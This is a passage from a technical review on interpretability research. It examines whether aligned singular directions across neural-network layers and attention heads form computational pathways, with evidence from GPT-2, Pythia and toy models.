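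Fernando and Guitchounts go too far in interpreting the narrowing as a limit on how many independent features a single pass through the network can carry. The effective rank counts the directions in which the final state is most sensitive to small changes, and a weak direction can still carry information if the input has a large enough component along it. The product also combines averaged, single-token Jacobians, so it doesn't describe the network's response to any particular text.

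### Matching matrices inside a block

Training leaves a clearer trace between the two matrices of a single block. Before Park could put the 48 blocks of the Jane Street network in order, the matrices had to be matched into pairs. Each block had an input matrix W, a ReLU and an output matrix W′. For every possible pair, Park divided the size of the product's trace by its Frobenius norm:

|tr(W′W)| / ‖W′W‖

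Correct pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and incorrect pairs never scored above 0.58. The measure therefore identified all 48 pairs without running the network.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) found the same signal in six families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. They wanted to detect whether one model descends from another, which requires knowing what all trained models have in common. The score matched every feed-forward output matrix to the main input matrix of its own block. In randomly initialised models, at most 4% of the matches were correct. The score also matched value matrices to output matrices, and query matrices to key matrices, without error in the models tested. The "gate" matrix that some feed-forward blocks contain was harder to match, with 68% correct in Qwen2.5 and 84% in a DeepSeek model.

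Perfect matching doesn't mean that the two matrices are strongly aligned. Using the singular value decompositions of W and W′, the trace is

tr(W′W) = Σⱼ Σₖ σ′ⱼσₖ (v′ⱼ·uₖ)(vₖ·u′ⱼ)

The first cosine is between an output direction of W and an input direction of W′. The second is between the direction the block responds to and the direction it adds along. A term contributes only if both cosines are nonzero, and a large total can come from many small terms. In Park's network, the part of W′W proportional to the identity matrix accounted for 6% to 22% of the sum of its squared entries. In the small GPT-2 models that Thakur and Khoury trained, the share was about 2%. In high dimensions, the share for mismatched matrices is far smaller than that, so even a small share can identify a matrix's correct partner.

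The signal depends on skip connections, as the shared directions in image classifiers do. Thakur and Khoury trained a 24-block network with skip connections and another without. The score paired all the matrices correctly in the first network and only 3% in the second. Without a skip connection, the output of a pair of layers can use different axes from the pair's input. This removes the trace even if the two layers match perfectly in the space between them, so the failure in the second network isn't evidence that its layers were misaligned.

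Researchers disagree about why the signal arises. Park derives it from the idea that trained blocks roughly preserve the length of small changes. If the full Jacobian I + R preserves squared lengths on average, then

2 · tr(R) + ‖R‖² = 0

on average over inputs, so the trace of R must be negative. With each ReLU on half the time, the trace of W′W must be negative too, as it was in all 48 blocks. Thakur and Khoury object that in GPT-2 models of four sizes, the trained Jacobians were 5 to 12 times further from preserving relative lengths than those of random networks.

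They suggest instead that the two matrices become coordinated because each one's gradient depends on the other. When they shuffled the output matrices' gradients between blocks during training, the score fell by 68%, but the shuffling would also have disrupted whatever else the blocks were learning. They present their explanation as plausible rather than proven.

The sign of the trace is relevant to Aubry and colleagues' assumption about language models. About 86% of the traces in the GPT-2 models were negative, which suggests that feed-forward blocks tend to subtract some of what they respond to. A Jacobian of the form USUᵀ can't have a negative trace, because its gains are never negative. The weight products leave out attention and the nonlinearity, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it is a second reason to doubt that a language model's blocks simply amplify a common set of directions.

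## When a chain of aligned directions counts as a computational pathway

In a linear network with aligned layers, each chain of matching directions carries one part of the learned function, and the chains add up to the whole function. In other networks, a chain can have cosines close to 1 at every layer and still carry no signal. The cosines don't account for the gains, the data, the nonlinearities or what happens later in the network. A chain counts as a pathway only if it carries a signal on real inputs and the network uses that signal, and showing this takes an experiment.

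### The case from linear networks

In a balanced linear network with distinct gains, each chain carries its part of the input through every layer without mixing it with the rest. Deleting the k-th term from any one layer deletes the k-th mode of the network's function and leaves the other modes intact. If training started from small weights on whitened data, each chain also has its own learning curve and matches one singular direction of the task. These properties seem sufficient for a chain to count as a computational pathway in this setting.

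*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extends the argument to networks that compute nonlinear functions. These networks consist of linear modules, with gates that switch modules on or off for each input. The paper defines a pathway as a route from input to output through these modules. If the data statistics for the different routes share singular vectors and the weights start aligned with them, each mode still learns as an independent chain of single numbers. Four pathways, each active on one example, can solve exclusive-or (answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on), which no linear network can do. The predicted learning curve closely matched those of ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and small starting weights. But Saxe and colleagues chose the gates by hand, whereas a ReLU network's gates depend on its weights and input.

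### Which cosines the function leaves free

Aligned and misaligned layers can compute the same linear function, as the shear example showed. In other networks, how much alignment can vary without changing the function depends on what lies between the two matrices.

With a ReLU between the layers, one can still rescale each unit. Suppose the first layer multiplies two units by 4 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 1 and 2. The first layer's strongest output direction is unit 1 and the second layer's strongest input direction is unit 2, so the cosine between these two directions is 0. If we multiply the incoming weight of unit 2 by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3, the gains become 4 and 3 in the first layer and 1 and 0.67 in the second. The network still computes the same function, but the cosine is now 1.

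Nyström gives a similar construction, in which rescaling one ReLU unit removes the mismatch between a layer's outputs and the network's sensitivities. Nyström concludes only that alignment describes the weights and depends on how they represent the function, not that it is arbitrary. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the training data can add more freedom in choosing the weights, either when a layer's activations don't span its whole space or when several ReLUs turn on for exactly the same examples.

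In an attention head, the scores depend only on QᵀK. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix and compensating in K leaves the scores unchanged but changes the angles between the two matrices' output directions inside the head. Many recent models rotate queries and keys according to their position, which removes most of this freedom. The singular vectors of QᵀK and of the value-output product OᵀV don't change, so a chain that passes through attention heads should use these rather than the singular vectors of the separate matrices.

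The residual stream allows fewer changes of coordinates, because every block uses the same ones. Most transformers also normalise the length of the stream before each block. Once the normalisation's weights are absorbed into the next matrices, the only general changes of coordinates that preserve the function are rotations, reflections and an overall scaling. None of these affects a cosine, so cosines between blocks are better defined than cosines between the two matrices inside a block.

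Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, look for a measure that stays the same under any change of coordinates. They prove that if the same invertible matrix transforms two subspaces, only the dimension of their intersection is certain to stay the same. They conclude that alignment measures should compare subspaces rather than individual directions.

However, the theorem doesn't apply to the changes allowed between adjacent layers, because changing one layer's outputs requires the inverse change in the next layer. Suppose W has a single output direction, along (1, 0), and W′ has a single input direction, along (1, 1). The lines along these directions meet only at zero. Applying the earlier shear to W and undoing it in W′ leaves W′W unchanged but turns the input direction of W′ to (1, 0), so the two lines now coincide. The rank of W′W also stays the same, but it is a property of the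 function the two layers compute, not of their alignment.

Weight decay is a better reply to this objection because it pushes pairs of linear layers towards alignment. Xiao and colleagues show that when a linear output layer is trained on fixed features with squared error, the loss gives no gradient to the part of the layer that responds to directions the features never occupy. Weight decay λ therefore shrinks that part as e^(−λt), at half the rate at which it reduces the imbalance between linear layers. If training lasts long enough, decay can remove connections that no input uses.

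Early alignment is another reason to test whether the network uses a chain, but it isn't evidence that it does. In Yunis and colleagues' modular-addition transformer, the directions that eventually dominated aligned early, so alignment may mark structure that the network is still learning. But their random-label networks also aligned early and later lost the alignment.

### Gains and data

A poorly aligned pair of directions can carry more signal than a well-aligned one if its gains are larger. A pair with gains of 10 and 10 and a cosine of 0.1 contributes 10 to the product W′W, while a pair with gains of 1 and 1 and a cosine of 1 contributes only 1. In 64 dimensions, 0.1 is the chance level, so a strong signal can pass between directions that are no better aligned than random ones.

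Nor does a large gain matter if no input uses it. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over real inputs x to the first layer. The typical size of the input along vₖ is then √(vₖᵀCvₖ), and in a linear pair the signal from channel k of one layer to channel j of the next has a typical size of

σ′ⱼ σₖ |v′ⱼ·uₖ| √(vₖᵀCvₖ)

| Gains | Cosine | Typical input along the chain | Typical signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
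| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

One can also use the data to choose the directions from the start. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) first rescale each layer's activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and drop the directions in which they hardly vary. They then compute the next layer's derivatives with respect to the rescaled activations on every example, and find the singular vectors of all these derivatives together. This removes directions that carry no activation and directions that don't affect the next layer.

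In a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU units, the method found one direction in each layer, from the pixels to the output, that accounted for almost all of the separation between animals and vehicles. Principal components, which don't take into account the effect on later layers, spread the distinction over several directions.

A connection's effect also depends on what other parts of the model contribute at its far end. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expanded a one-layer transformer into about 331 million direct connections between its tokens, positions, learned features and predictions. The largest connection from the token "IN" to a next token raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its effect on the model's output was about a thousand times smaller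 than that of the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model made "utions" unlikely.

Large signals can also cancel each other. One feature in this model, active on line breaks, received strong inputs about position through two routes, but their sum was nearly constant. Anyone examining only one route would wrongly conclude that position determines when the feature is active.

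Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output, which raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. Removing the connections with the smallest weights raised it more. But large weights aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on tokens that occur in Chinese text, and these weights lowered the loss.

### A graph of singular directions

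*Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) describes a whole network as a graph of the alignment between its layers. Each node is one term of a layer's singular value decomposition. Each edge connects an output direction of one layer to an input direction of the next, and its weight is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The graph includes an edge only if its weight exceeds a threshold based on random directions.

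The first example is a ReLU classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 40 units. Before training, the edges looked random. After five passes through the data, strong edges connected the directions with high gains, while those with low gains still looked randomly connected. Removing the low-gain group changed the accuracy by no more than about 1%. This shows that the high-gain group is sufficient for nearly the same accuracy, but it doesn't test any individual chain.

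The threshold was also lenient, since 15% of random pairs pass it. In 40 dimensions, that means any pair with a cosine above about 0.23. The graph has 640,000 possible chains from its first layer of nodes to its last, so a random network would contain about 2,160 complete chains. With a cosine threshold of about 0.5, we would expect only one random edge among the 1,600 pairs between two hidden layers.

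In several VGG image classifiers, Meller and Berkouk found a chain of strong connections between the top directions of many consecutive layers, which they call a "super-feature". Its activations traced the outlines of objects, and over 1,000 photographs they resembled the output of a standard edge detector more closely than the other directions' activations did. This is evidence that the chain carries a signal, but Meller and Berkouk didn't remove it to test whether the classifier needs it. As in the softmax-temperature experiments, the top directions may also partly reflect average activity, which could be high around outlines for many reasons.

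Directions can be strongly aligned without serving any function. In another VGG network, trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations, the weakest directions of neighbouring layers were strongly aligned. Their gains were negligible, so the corresponding units could be removed without changing the network's behaviour. Meller and Berkouk suggest that these alignments are traces of features that the network discarded during training.

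They acknowledge that the graph leaves out the nonlinearity and "cannot be used for calculations". Its edges also omit the gains. They point out that rotating the axes along which the nonlinearity acts would leave every edge unchanged but would generally change the function the network computes.

### When a ReLU comes between two layers

A ReLU can block a signal, split it between directions or merge it with another. Suppose a layer's output is s times (0.71, −0.71). A ReLU turns this into (0.71, 0) when s is 1 and (0, 0.71) when s is −1. In both cases, half of the signal stays on the original line and an equal amount appears along the perpendicular direction (0.71, 0.71). The perpendicular part is |s|/2, so it is the same for s and −s.

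If the next layer has (0.71, 0.71) as an input direction, it receives the absolute value of a signal whose direction is orthogonal to its own. This is a real computation across two layers, but a search for aligned directions would not find it because the cosine between the weights is 0. The average Jacobian would not show it either if both signs of the signal are equally common, because the derivative is 1/2 for one sign and −1/2 for the other.

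Xiao and colleagues measured a related kind of mixing in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Their measure is zero when the average ReLU gate keeps the subspace that the features occupy separate from the rest of the space, and it is always zero for a linear network. It was about 1.2 in a 10-layer ReLU network and 1.5 in a 50-layer one. These values confirm that ReLUs mix directions in trained networks, but because the gate is averaged over inputs, they don't show what happens to a particular chain on a particular input.

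One possible reply draws on the gated networks described earlier. A ReLU network without offsets is linear for any fixed pattern of active units, so one can look for chains separately within each group of inputs that share a pattern. This is difficult in large networks because they have a huge number of patterns.

Even with known gates, one direction can belong to many pathways. In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues connected seven groups of inputs to seven groups of outputs through a shared hidden module. They trained the network on 28 of the 49 possible routes, and it also performed perfectly on the other 21. Because every route depended on this module, removing one of its directions would affect them all.

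### More features than dimensions

Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so a layer can't have more of them than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small ReLU networks can represent more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely active. The features then overlap and interfere with each other, and the paper describes how a nonlinearity filters out some of the interference.

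A chain of singular vectors does not always correspond to the features that the network uses. For example, a plane can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two negative values. If a layer treats the three features equally, its two singular values are the same and its singular vectors are arbitrary. Even if one singular vector lies along the first feature, removing it also removes part of the other two features.

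Overlapping features also create unwanted connections between layers, which is probably how "IN" came to favour "utions". In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two small networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starts. The connections that the task required were positive in both networks, while the unwanted connections in one were unrelated to those in the other. Retraining from a new random start could therefore help to tell the two kinds apart, if features can be matched between the networks. A connection's size is a less reliable guide, because the two kinds overlapped in size in a more realistic version of the model.

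Superposition may also explain why the method that found the animal-vehicle chain didn't work on GPT-2 small. The first four directions it found there tracked position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and the connections remained dense. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which the method assumes they don't.

Superposition in the network as a whole, however, doesn't rule out a match between singular vectors and features within one component. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, which it arranged in opposite pairs. When they added an attention head that had to detect one feature in the query and another in the key, these two features became orthogonal to all the others and matched the top singular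 vectors of QᵀK. The same happened with 20 query-key pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. When the head had to detect more features than it had dimensions, some of them had to share directions.

### A test for pathways

These objections suggest four requirements for calling a chain a pathway:

1. The cosines along the chain exceed those of unrelated directions with the same dimension, allowing for the number of pairs searched.
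2. On real inputs, the activations have a substantial component along each direction of the chain, and these components vary together from layer to layer.
3. Removing the connection between two links of the chain changes the network's output more than removing or adding other components of equal norm does.
4. The change is the specific one that the experimenter predicted, and the network's other behaviour stays the same.

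The first requirement distinguishes an aligned chain from other ways of passing a signal. A connection that fails this requirement may still matter, as the ReLU example shows, but alignment does not explain why.

For the third requirement, the experimenter should remove only the joint component, the part of one channel's output that the next channel receives. In a linear pair, this means subtracting

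σ′ⱼ (v′ⱼ·uₖ) u′ⱼuₖᵀ

from W′. That deletes the term for channels j and k from W′W and leaves every other term alone. With a ReLU in between, one can run the first layer with and without its k-th term, and pass the second result only to channel j of the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues remove individual connections in much the same way. The controls should match the change in activations as well as the norm of the weights, because a random direction in a wide layer usually carries little activation.

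A chain can fail the third requirement even if the network uses it. If two chains carry the same signal, the network may still work after losing either one, so the experimenter would have to remove both to see their effect.

The animal-vehicle chain nearly passes. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the activation along the chain's direction with its average for the correct group, animals or vehicles, and accuracy over the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The classifier originally put 88.2% of images in the correct group, so it got the exact class right for about 54% of those images. If the remaining images are no harder, correcting only the confusions between animals and vehicles should therefore raise overall accuracy to about 54%. This result fits the fourth requirement well. But the intervention changed the activation along a direction instead of removing a connection between two layers,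 and there was no control intervention of equal size.

### The test on a small network

An example network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and must output whether a is 1. In the data, a and b are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and c is always 0. The first layer has 100 ReLU units. Each input activates its own group of 25 units equally, with gains of 5 for a, 6 for b and 10 for c.

The second layer has one channel for each group, with gains of 2, 3 and 4. Each channel gives equal weight to 20 of the units in its group and to 5 units that no input activates, so its cosine with the matching output direction is 0.8, compared with a chance level of 0.08 in 100 dimensions. All the active units are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing.

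The second layer's outputs are A, B and C. The last layer computes a score of A + B + C for "yes" and 4 + B for "no", and the network gives the answer with the higher score. The table compares the three chains. The typical signal is the root mean square over the data.

| Chain | Cosine between first two layers | Cosine with last layer's strongest input | Gains times first cosine | Typical signal | Wrong answers after removal |
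|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.8 | 0.50 | 32 | 0 | 0% |
| b | 0.8 | 0.71 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 0% |
| a | 0.8 | 0.50 | 8 | 5.7 | 50% |

All three chains meet the first requirement. The chain for c fails the second because the data never activate it. The chain for b carries the largest signal and aligns best with the last layer, but it fails the third requirement because it raises both scores equally, so removing it changes no answer.

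The chain for a has the smallest gains, yet the network depends on it. As predicted, removing its connection turns every "yes" into "no" and leaves every "no" unchanged, because A drops from 8 to 0 when a is 1. A control is to subtract a component of the same norm that links a random perpendicular direction to A. This typically changes A by about 1 when b is 1, too little to change an answer. Removing the chain for b is a stricter control, because it removes a larger signal and still changes no answer.

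These results depend on the data as well as the weights. If the network received an input with c equal to 1, the unused chain would add 32 to the score for "yes" and determine the answer.

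## Evidence from attention heads that communicate along singular directions

In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, some attention heads influence later heads through just one or two singular directions of their weight matrices. Editing those directions changes where the later heads attend. This is the best evidence so far that matching singular directions can carry a signal that a trained language model uses. But the heads are often several layers apart, and the directions are mostly not the strongest ones in their matrices.

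### Three routes from one head to another

An attention head adds its output to the residual stream. Let A = OᵀV be the earlier head's value-output matrix. For the later head, let A′ be the matrix of the same kind and let B = QᵀK, so that the score for position x attending to position y is xᵀBy. The earlier head's output can enter the later head in three ways:

| Route | Product of matrices | What it changes in the later head |
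|---|---|---|
| Query | BᵀA | Where the head attends from the position that received the output |
| Key | BA | How strongly that position attracts attention |
| Value | A′A | What the head copies from that position |

The left and right singular vectors of B are both input directions. The left ones apply to the position that attends, and the right ones to the position it attends to. On these direct routes, normalisation is the only nonlinear operation between the two matrices, even if the heads are several layers apart.

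The usual measure of the match is the composition score, which dates from 2021. For the query route it is

‖BᵀA‖ / (‖B‖ · ‖A‖)

with Frobenius norms, and the other routes use their own products. If we put in the singular value decompositions, the square of the score turns out to be an average of squared cosines between the output directions of A and the input directions of B, weighted by their squared gains. The score therefore detects a match between any two directions, whatever their ranks. It also doesn't depend on which singular vectors we choose when gains are equal, a property that the forum post *formalizing composition* argues any such measure should have.

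The score for two random heads is about 1/√d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the chance level is 0.036. A perfect match between one output direction of head A and one input direction of head B barely raises the score. Each head has at most 64 nonzero singular values, and if these are all equal and the other directions are unrelated, the match raises the score to 0.039. Scoring only the matching component of A against B gives 0.125, more than three times chance.

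Subtracting the score of random matrices corrects for width, but not for directions that many trained heads may share. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of GPT-2 heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split the heads' matrices into singular directions and scored each direction separately. Their experiments with those directions gave the first causal evidence that heads communicate along them.

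### A signal about position in GPT-2

The evidence comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Earlier work had identified the heads involved. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, both counted from zero) detects that "Tom" has occurred before. Four "inhibition" heads respond by reducing the attention of a "mover" head, 9.9, to the first "Tom". The mover head copies the name it attends to.

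For most of these links, one or two directions stood out:

| Earlier head | Later head | Route | Rank of the direction in the earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 7.9 | Value | 2nd and 3rd |
| 7.9 | 9.9 | Query | 7th |
| 8.6 | 9.9 | Query | 3rd |
| 8.10 | 9.9 | Query | 2nd |

In head 8.6, the best direction scored five standard deviations above the head's average. The largest of 64 normally distributed values would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so this is a clear outlier. The key route from head 4.11 to head 5.5 had no such outlier. Since that link is well established, the lack of an outlier may mean that it uses many directions at once.

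To test whether the model uses the directions, Merullo and colleagues set singular values to zero one at a time. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the wrong one. Removing the best-matched direction from one inhibition head lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the edit had little effect.

Another test kept only one direction in each inhibition head. The difference was about 0.3 when this was the best-matched direction and 0.04 when it was the head's strongest direction, compared with 0.7 in the unedited model. Measuring only the strongest directions would therefore have missed almost all of the signal.

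They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the best-matched direction. A large multiple with one sign made the mover head avoid the first name, and one with the opposite sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. Multiples of other directions, or of directions from random heads, didn't have this effect. The signal therefore encodes the position of a name rather than the name itself.

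Other researchers had warned that replacing activations within a subspace can mislead, because the effect may not arise in the way it seems to. Merullo and colleagues responded by exchanging the signal between pairs of prompts that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and reversed its answer in 35% of cases, compared with 0% for a baseline from the earlier work and 45% for a direction optimised for the purpose. The singular directions came fairly close to the optimised one even though they had not been fitted to the task.

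The same directions also affect a different task, in which the model sees a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and must name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues set the signal in three inhibition directions according to the position of the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and reached about 51% with eight, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. This shows that later heads respond to the signal outside the original task, but not that the model could do better by itself, because the experimenters supplied the answer's position.

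A high composition score doesn't guarantee such an effect. Of all the earlier heads, head 8.3 had the direction with the highest score for the mover head's queries, but removing that direction changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. On ordinary web text, adding a large multiple of it had an inconsistent effect, raising the mover head's attention to the expected word from only 9% to 12% on average. The weights helped identify candidate directions, but only the interventions distinguished this one from the inhibition directions.

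### Tracing signals on real inputs

A composition score depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start instead from a score that a head computes on a particular prompt and split it along the singular directions of B:

xᵀBy = Σₖ σₖ (x·uₖ)(vₖ·y)

In GPT-2 small, this gives 64 terms per head, some positive and some negative. The method discards the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less and treats the rest as the signal. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often only two or three.

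Those counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the rule cancels small positive terms against negative ones. Even if the 64 terms were independent random numbers, the rule would keep only about four or five when their total was one standard deviation above zero. The recurrence of the same directions across 256 prompts is stronger evidence. Head 8.6 consistently used about six, and head 4.11, which attends to the previous word, used mainly one. Head 3.0 used a broad range, as expected of a head that has to check whether whole words are identical.

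Franco and Crovella then looked for the source of each signal. They projected the output of every earlier head onto the remaining directions, kept the smallest group of heads that supplied 70% of the total, and repeated the procedure from those heads. The projection made head 8.6 stand out as an input to the mover heads, whereas without it so many heads seemed to contribute that the known links were not visible. The published circuit included 52% of the heads in the most frequent traced links, and these heads made up 69% of that circuit.

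They tested individual links by subtracting the signal from the residual stream or adding it a second time. Subtracting it reduced the model's preference for the correct name in nearly every link tested, and adding it increased the preference. One version of the edit changed only the later head's input, so it targeted a single connection instead of everything the earlier head affects. These local edits were small, generally keeping the residual stream's cosine with its original value above 0.999 and typically changing its length by less than 1%.

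For comparison, they edited the same number of singular directions chosen from those the later head was not using. This control is useful, but it matches only the number of directions. Unused directions may carry less activation, so removing them may be a smaller change.

### Accounting for competition between positions

Because of the softmax, a head's attention to a position depends on how that position's score compares with the scores of the others. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) aims to find signals that cause a head to attend to one position over the others. The accompanying poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as a position's score minus the average score of the others. This quantity is linear, so one can divide it exactly among singular directions and earlier components, including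 feed-forward layers.

The method found small subspaces, and editing the signals in them affected performance. It also found low-dimensional "control signals" in GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2 2B that make heads put most of their attention on the first token, which heads often do when there is nothing useful to copy.

However, relative attention can overstate how much needs explaining. Suppose one position scores 4, another scores 3 and eight others score −10. The first position's relative attention is about 12.6, but lowering its score by 1 would cut its share of attention from 73% to 50%. A method that accounts for all 12.6 will include components that barely matter.

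Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore work with the softmax itself. Their method, ACC++, treats every combination of one earlier component and one singular direction as a possible signal. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then removes the largest until the weight falls below a threshold. Most of the signals that it found used a single singular direction. The resulting circuits for the names task were much smaller than those from the 2025 method:

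| Model | Links, 2025 method | Links, ACC++ | Signals with a description that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a language model judged whether the description fitted passages where the signal was strong better than it fitted random passages. Most of the signals in the largest model failed this test, even though it is lenient.

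Pythia and Gemma also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token representations, so each head keeps a single matrix B. One singular direction of B corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream at each position, so even a one-dimensional signal between two heads doesn't have a fixed direction in these models.

The traces also show that the same head can depend on different signals in different prompts. When the correct name came second in GPT-2's prompts, four heads marked it with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and mover head 9.9 attended to the name because of that feature. When the correct name came first, head 9.9 received quite different signals, even though its weights and the task were the same. A channel found in the weights is therefore at most one that the model can use, and activations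 are needed to determine when the model uses it.

ACC++ traces signals from one attention head to another but stops at the nonlinear parts of the network. It can identify a feed-forward layer as the source of a signal but does not trace what caused the layer to produce it, which matters for longer chains.

### Other ways to find the directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) chose the directions by optimisation. They gave each singular direction of the attention and feed-forward matrices a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusted the weights to reproduce the model's predictions on a task while keeping as few directions as possible. For the value-output and feed-forward matrices, they replaced the part that the weights suppressed with activations from an altered prompt.

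A sparse set of directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour on the names task. Different directions within a single mover head seemed to have different functions, although Ahmad and colleagues found some hard to interpret. On a task about gendered pronouns, scaling certain directions reliably shifted the prediction between "he" and "she". The method shows that the chosen directions are sufficient for a task, but not which earlier direction feeds which later one.

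*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits query and key matrices into smaller components. One query component in layer 1 is highly active on forms of the verb "to be", but it often has no causal importance on those words. It can affect attention only if a key component that interacts strongly with it in the weights is also active at an earlier word.

### When singular vectors match features

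All these methods assume that the singular vectors of B are good candidates for the features that a head detects. Franco and colleagues prove when this is true for a head trained to attend only if feature x₁ is present at one position and feature y₁ at the other. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur at the first position, and those of Y the features at the second. After training, B has a single nonzero gain, with singular vectors proportional to

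(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ and (YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ and YYᵀ are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors equal the features. Otherwise, the singular vectors differ from the features. For example, suppose there are only two features at the first position, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head has to detect the first feature. The formula gives the direction (0.8, −0.6). Its cosine with the first feature is 0.8, and it is perpendicular to the second, so the head responds only to the first.

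An earlier head that adds the first feature would add it along (1, 0), so the cosine between the two heads' directions would be 0.8 even though the later head detects the feature as well as possible. Overlap between features can therefore lower the cosine between heads that communicate successfully. Near-orthogonality matters more when a head detects several features, because its singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other. In the toy networks described earlier, training made the relevant features orthogonal, which Franco and colleagues attribute to the penalty for interference between features.

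Features in real models are spread unevenly. To estimate how this affects the alignment between features and singular vectors, researchers measured the unevenness in GPT-2, using directions found by sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into many rarely active features) as a stand-in for the features. They then imposed similar unevenness on a toy model with fixed features. The mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even when the unevenness was near the highest level found in GPT-2.

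The true features of a language model are unknown, so a consequence of the theory was tested instead. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular directions should account for most of a head's relative attention. The test used heads in Pythia-160M known to take part in the names task, at checkpoints throughout training. The relative attention became concentrated in fewer directions, and typically one to four were enough to account for it. In GPT-2, a few directions were also enough in most cases.

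Franco and colleagues also rotated the singular vectors at random while leaving the gains unchanged, and the concentration disappeared. This control addresses the problem with simple counts and rules out a few large gains as the explanation. The largest terms often came from directions with some of the smallest gains. But not all heads showed strong concentration. The result also doesn't identify the features, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors might instead match directions that many features share.

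### How these channels differ from aligned layers

These channels are unlike the layer alignment in balanced linear networks, where each singular direction aligns with the direction of the same rank in the next layer. In GPT-2, a head's seventh direction can affect a head two layers later, while its strongest direction has almost no effect on the same behaviour. An alignment score for adjacent matrices would not detect this, and neither would the single-token overlaps of Fernando and Guitchounts, which leave out queries and keys.

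The cause is probably different too, because the conservation law applies to the queries and keys within a head but not to matrices in different blocks. Franco and Crovella's 2024 paper suggests another mechanism. For a given size, the change to B that most raises the score for position x attending to position y is a multiple of xyᵀ, whose singular vectors lie along x and y. Training would then turn a head's input directions towards the signals it needs to detect, including those that earlier heads add, without requiring any balance between the two heads' weights.

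Of all the examples, the inhibition signal comes closest to meeting the earlier criteria for a pathway. Its direction stands out from the others in the weights, it is active on real prompts, and removing it weakens the predicted behaviour. Reversing it changes which name the mover head avoids. However, deleting a singular value removes the signal for every later layer, not just the mover head. Franco and Crovella's local edits isolate single connections better, but their signals often use several directions, and their controls don't match the size of the edit.

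Most of this evidence comes from one task and from models with well under a billion parameters, and most of the tests concern single links. Merullo and colleagues intervened on both links of the route from head 3.0 through an inhibition head to the mover head, but this chain is still short compared with the depth of the network. The results support the idea that particular heads communicate along a few matched directions, but they don't show that a network's computation generally consists of long chains of singular directions.

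### Channels during training

Two studies follow parts of these channels through training. Merullo and colleagues found that inhibition head 6.6 in Pythia-160M affects a mover head three layers later mainly through its third-strongest direction. They took this direction from the fully trained model and projected the activations of earlier checkpoints onto it to see when the model began to separate prompts by the order of the names. Adding the fully trained component to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

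Franco and colleagues tracked how concentrated the attention scores became in the same model. In their toy network, they could also follow the directions. The singular vector for the most important feature turned towards that feature at around step 1,500, while the feature hardly moved. The next singular vector settled by about step 4,000, and its feature then abruptly became perpendicular to the first feature. This order resembles that of deep linear networks, which learn strong modes before weak ones.

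Neither study measures when one head's output direction comes to match another's input direction. Merullo and colleagues used a direction fixed at the end of training, and Franco and colleagues examined the later head's response without tracking the earlier head's weights. Researchers could test this more directly by decomposing both heads at each of Pythia's public checkpoints, measuring the match between their directions, and removing the connection to see whether the mover head's attention changes. This would show whether the match appears before the model uses the signal or develops along with it.
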